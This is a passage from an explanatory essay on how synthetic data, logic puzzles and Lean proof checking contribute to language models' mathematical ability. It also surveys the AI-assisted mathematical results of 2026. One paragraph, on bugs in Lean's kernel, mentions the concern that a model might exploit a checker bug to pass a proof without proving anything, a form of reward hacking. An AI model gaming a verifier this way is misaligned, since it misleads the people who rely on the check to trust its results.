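The smaller model learned the word problems better through SFT, but its reading improved more through reinforcement learning. Kabra and colleagues conclude that SFT fails to teach the general skill of combining facts. But the SFT solutions came straight from the program that generated the problems, so they included none of the exploring and checking that seemed to matter in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

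To find out how much of the gain came from formatting, the researchers trained the models with a reward only for formatting the final answer correctly. This hardly changed the smaller model's score on HotpotQA (0.38), so its gain came from more than formatting. The researchers say the same of the larger model, but the formatting reward alone raised its score to 0.64, a rise equal to about two thirds of its total gain.

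Another program, PhantomWiki, generates groups of 25 fictional people and an article about each. A question might ask for the nephew of a friend of someone who likes birdwatching. Reinforcement learning on these questions raised Qwen3-0.6B's F1 on five benchmarks by 56% to 131% in relative terms, from low starting scores (0.14 on one benchmark). Training on real questions worked better, but people have to write them. Because the people in the articles are fictional, the model can't have gained any useful facts. Its working on real questions also included the correct intermediate answers more often, which is good evidence that its reasoning improved.

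### Logic puzzles that raise maths scores

Transfer also occurs from logic puzzles to mathematics. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, started with 400 types of logic puzzle, each with a program to generate examples and another to check answers. Their system, SSLogic, uses language models to write and debug new pairs of programs. Several independently written solvers must agree on each answer, and other models then try to solve the puzzle from its text alone. Two rounds of this process produced 953 types and 21,389 puzzles.

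The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on different mixtures with reinforcement learning:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 5.6% | 60.4% |
| Original puzzles | 13.8% | 11.0% | 77.1% |
| SSLogic puzzles | 17.3% | 14.0% | 80.8% |
| Competition maths | 26.5% | 15.2% | 83.5% |
| Competition maths and SSLogic puzzles | 29.7% | 22.4% | 87.8% |

The advertised gain of 3 points on AIME 2025 compares training on the new puzzles with training on the original ones. Compared with no training, the new puzzles added 8.4 points. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen base models can improve a lot in mathematics even when trained with random rewards, so the larger figure is harder to interpret.

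Adding puzzles to maths training is a better test, since the maths problems should already have brought out much of the model's existing knowledge. Between steps 160 and 240, the AIME 2025 score slipped from 16.1% to 15.2% with maths alone, but rose from 19.2% to 22.4% with puzzles added. The extra variety seems to have kept the training useful after maths problems alone had stopped improving the score.

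More varied training data didn't always help. When the mixture also included ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must find the rule behind patterns on a coloured grid, the model got better at those puzzles but scored 18.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 26.5% after training on maths alone. The gains were also small for Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, which could already reason well. Training on the SSLogic puzzles raised its scores by 2.4 points on AIME 2024, 2.3 on AIME 2025 and 0.2 on MATH-500.

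## What do machine-checked proofs and the research results of 2026 show?

Most of the checks on generated data described so far cover only the final answer, so they can pass a bad argument. Formal mathematics uses a language that a computer can read, so a program can check the whole argument. Developers can have a model generate millions of proofs and keep only the correct ones. If synthetic data can greatly improve a system in any subject, it should do so in formal mathematics.

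### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs with software that checks them. In 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a complicated new proof, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean users also maintain Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in the language.

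Consider a proof that the sum of two even numbers m and n is even. In Mathlib, a number m is even if there is some a with m = a + a, so the goal is to find a number c such that m + n = c + c. The first command unpacks the assumptions into m = a + a and n = b + b. The second sets c = a + b. The goal is now a + a + b + b = (a + b) + (a + b), which an algebra command proves. If the second command had set c = a instead, no command could have proved the resulting goal.

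The kernel, a small program behind the commands, checks the finished proof down to the axioms. A language model can therefore guess freely, because the kernel rejects wrong guesses, including the slips that strong models still make in long additions. The flawed solution from the section on making data, which counted the same three course choices three times, would also fail in Lean, because it would require a proof that the three groups don't overlap when they do.

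Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. For example, its natural numbers have no negatives, so 0 − 1 is defined as 0. This makes "n − 1 is less than n" false for n = 0. A careless translation can make a true statement false or a hard one trivial. As SiliconANGLE (2026) notes, a mathematician still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

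The kernel can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike of them in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner has not seen one do this unprompted. His response was con-leche, a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. Kernel bugs also matter for training, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts.

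### AlphaGeometry's 100 million theorems

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, uses its own formal language instead of Lean. Trinh, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024). It learned without human proofs.

To make a training example, a program draws a random diagram, such as a triangle ABC with AB = AC and the midpoint D of BC. A deduction engine then applies known rules of geometry to find everything that follows, including that the angles at B and C are equal. The program traces which parts of the diagram the proof of this fact used. The proof needs D, because it compares the triangles ABD and ACD, but the theorem involves only A, B and C. The program therefore moves D out of the statement and into the proof, so a solver has to think of adding the midpoint.

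The engine can work out the consequences of a diagram, but it can't choose a point to add by itself, because there are infinitely many options. A language model trained on the examples suggests a point, the engine deduces what it can, and the two alternate until they reach the goal. The researchers generated about 500 million examples and had 100 million left after removing duplicates. About 9 million of those involved an added point.

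They tested the system on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). An average gold medallist would solve about 26.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| Full AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Trained on 20% of the data | 21 |
| Full data, keeping 8 candidate proofs during search instead of 512 | 21 |

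The model clearly learned something from the synthetic examples that the hand-written rules lacked. But the system solved only four more problems with five times as much data, and a wider search also added four. The hand-programmed engine solved almost half the problems without any training.

A later version, AlphaGeometry2, solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems from the Olympiads of 2000 to 2024. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report that one of its language models could solve 27 of them after training on about 200 million tokens, very early in its training. This looks like the curves for school problems, where most of the improvement comes from the first examples.

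### AlphaProof and its translated problems

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, works in Lean and covers algebra and number theory as well. Its developers first faced a shortage of human-written Lean, as Mathlib provided only about 300,000 proof steps for the model to imitate. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how they got around this.

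AlphaProof's developers trained a language model to translate math problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model turned about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements without proofs, with many versions of each problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove every statement by searching through possible commands, and it learned from each proof that Lean accepted.

A bad translation does little harm here. The formal statement may no longer match the original problem, but it is still a precise claim, and any proof of it that Lean accepts is valid. This is an advantage over datasets such as MathScale, where a wrong answer teaches the model something false. AlphaProof also trained repeatedly on its own output, which can lead to model collapse, but Lean's checking kept false proofs out of each new round.

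At the 2024 IMO, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Human contestants have nine hours for all six problems, while AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem it solved.

AlphaProof spent that time on a second kind of synthetic data. When it couldn't solve a problem, it generated hundreds of thousands of variants and trained on those. If the problem is to prove something for every n, a variant might cover only even n or ask for a weaker bound. On a larger set of past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved about 33% with two minutes of computing on one of Google's AI chips, 44% with twelve hours, and 58% when it could train on variants, which took the equivalent of 500 days on one chip.

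These figures show that practice on related problems helps, but it takes so much computing that we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the variants and how much from the extra computing. The practice also changes what a success means, because by the time AlphaProof solves a problem this way, it has trained on a great many similar ones. Lee and colleagues' addition model likewise reached 100 digits by working up through every shorter length.

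### Open provers

Developers of open provers have published more about what their data contributed. Xin, Guo and colleagues trained *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) on 8 million generated statements with proofs. Its score on miniF2F, a benchmark of school and Olympiad problems in Lean, rose as they increased the training set from a thousand examples to the full 8 million.

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the difficulty of its generated problems as the model improves, and trains the model to correct proofs that Lean has rejected. Its 8-billion-parameter version solved 84.6% of the miniF2F problems in 32 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is over 80 times larger, solved 82.4%. But Goedel-Prover-V2 started from a Qwen3 model that could already reason at length, so its lead isn't all due to the new data.

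By 2026, systems of this general type were producing new mathematics. In May, a Google DeepMind group described an agent that uses language models to propose proofs and Lean to verify them. The agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

### From Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

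Several systems reached gold-medal level at the IMO in July 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems with proofs in ordinary language. Lean's timeline lists two systems that used formal proofs: Harmonic's Aristotle, which won gold, and ByteDance's Seed Prover, which won silver.

Ten months later, an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* appeared at the start of August, with results on sphere packing, group theory and quantum games. The same month, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros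 lie where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

In September, OpenAI's next model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is intractable in general. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof has a Lean certificate, but only some of the other results do.

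Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself in about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) gives the length of a version in ordinary language as more than 250,000 pages. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

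The Riemann proof illustrates what formal checking makes possible. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it within a day, after confirming that the formal statement is right, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that several independent checkers accept it. Loeffler and Stoll had already put the statement in Mathlib, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody had written it to suit the proof. No person could read the whole proof in a lifetime, but one of the checkers got through it in 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

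### Did synthetic data make this possible?

These results refute the general claim that language models can only repeat mathematics they have seen, because the solution to an open problem can't be in the training data. But, as with the exam scores, secrecy about training makes it much harder to say how much of the success is due to generated examples.

The model behind the September and October results began training on 28 August and had resolved more than 100 open problems by 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the model only as an "internal frontier model". None of these sources shows how many of its training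 problems were synthetic, or how much its design and size had changed.

The best argument for synthetic data is that models had hardly anything else to learn from. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the Riemann proof probably contains more Lean than people have ever written. A model that writes this much Lean was very likely trained on generated proofs, since human ones are so scarce and Lean can check as many as a developer generates. AlphaProof and the open provers show that this kind of training works.

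This inference is reasonable for writing formal proofs but weaker for finding the ideas behind them. OpenAI's model found the arguments for the ten August results first and then translated them into Lean, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The Lean practice may have helped mainly with the translation.

More time to think and software built around the model also improve results without new training data. OpenAI evidently considers thinking time important, since it measured how often its models solved the unit-distance problem with different amounts of computing. For software, Nature describes a test in which university teams built systems that had existing chatbots check each other's answers. The team from ETH Zurich solved six of the ten problems and a team from Los Angeles came second. Both did better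 than OpenAI's own entry, which was ChatGPT without such a system.

Human guidance also contributed to the result. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, rather than giving it a single prompt, and steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

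It is also hard to know how reliable these systems are. When OpenAI announced the ten August results, Willison (2026) observed that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. This doesn't make the proofs less correct, but comparing two ways of training would require a success rate.

Published experiments indicate that generated theorems alone can train a model to add the right points to an Olympiad diagram, that more generated proofs raise an open prover's score, and that practice on variants, with a great deal of computing, lets AlphaProof solve problems it otherwise couldn't. I think synthetic data were probably essential to the proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, but no published experiment tests this.

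### Finding the key idea

*The Missing Primitive* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) investigates which part of solving a hard problem gives models the most trouble. A "primitive" is the paper's term for the observation that makes a problem solvable. In the earlier problem about the last digit of 7^100, the primitive is the observation that the last digits repeat in a cycle, not the calculation that uses it.

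They chose 182 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. GPT-5.4 drafted the primitive for each from the official solution, and three experts reviewed it. Twelve models then had to state the key idea from the problem alone, solve the problem normally, and solve it with the idea supplied. These are some of the results:

| Model | States the key idea | Solves the problem | Solves it when given the idea |
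|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 67% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59% | 51% | 72% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 53% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7% | 26% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 6% | 18% | 43% |

Supplying the idea raised every model's score by 18 to 30 points. In 83.6% of failures, the model had also failed to state the idea. Xing and colleagues conclude that finding the idea is the main bottleneck.

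The first column probably underestimates some models. Qwen3.6-27B could state the idea in advance for only half as many problems as it solved, and the idea typically appeared about a quarter of the way through its working. It seems to find ideas by trying things out, so asking for them in advance is an unfair test. The results may also favour OpenAI's models, because GPT-5.4 drafted the reference answers.

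Strong and weak models also differ in ways the overall figure doesn't show. GPT-5.4 failed to solve 60 problems but failed to state the idea for only 32, so a missing idea can account for at most about half of its failures. Three smaller Qwen models lacked the idea in 294 of their 341 failures, but in half of those 294 cases, the model still failed once it had the idea. Models evidently also have trouble carrying out a solution.

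Fine-tuning the three Qwen models on human-written proofs for 709 problems from PhD qualifying exams did little to fix this. It repaired about 20% of the failures where only the idea had been missing, and 7% of those where the model couldn't use the idea either. It also caused new failures, and the 9-billion-parameter model's score fell from 38.5% to 32.4%. Training that model on its own attempts instead, with guidance from a copy that could see the key idea, raised its score to 44.0%. This result is promising but not conclusive, because the gain was ten problems in one training run.

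### New ideas or old ones?

Mathematicians disagree about how original the AI proofs are. In August, Howlett reported in Scientific American that two of the ten OpenAI results relied on recent work without proper credit (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-authored, and he called this research misconduct.

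Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, found that the key step in another proof combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. He thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit those papers in their own, and he mainly blames the company's publicity. OpenAI had announced that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, a claim it later corrected. In October it promised better citations in future releases. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long worked on the Unique Games Conjecture, still found the citations in its proof "often irrelevant and confusing".

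The dispute over credit is serious, but combining known ideas in a new way is also something that small models struggled to do in controlled experiments. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both of the earlier papers on group theory, called the new proof creative as well as elementary. The Unique Games proof seems to do more than combine known ideas. Moshkovitz, who found it almost unreadable, said it introduces a completely new kind of code, built by a strange recursive construction.

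New ideas have been scarcer in the search for unusual elliptic curves. Elliptic curves have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank measures how many independent families of fractional solutions it has. Between August and November 2026, people working with AI raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. One of them estimates that they searched about 10^19 curves. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new curves came from a technique that mathematician Noam Elkies devised in 2006, although an amateur, Samuel Li, has since found more surfaces on which it works.

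Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can grow without limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the record curves, thinks answering this would take a new idea. Generating curves and checking points on them is easy, but more examples don't by themselves show why a limit should or shouldn't exist.
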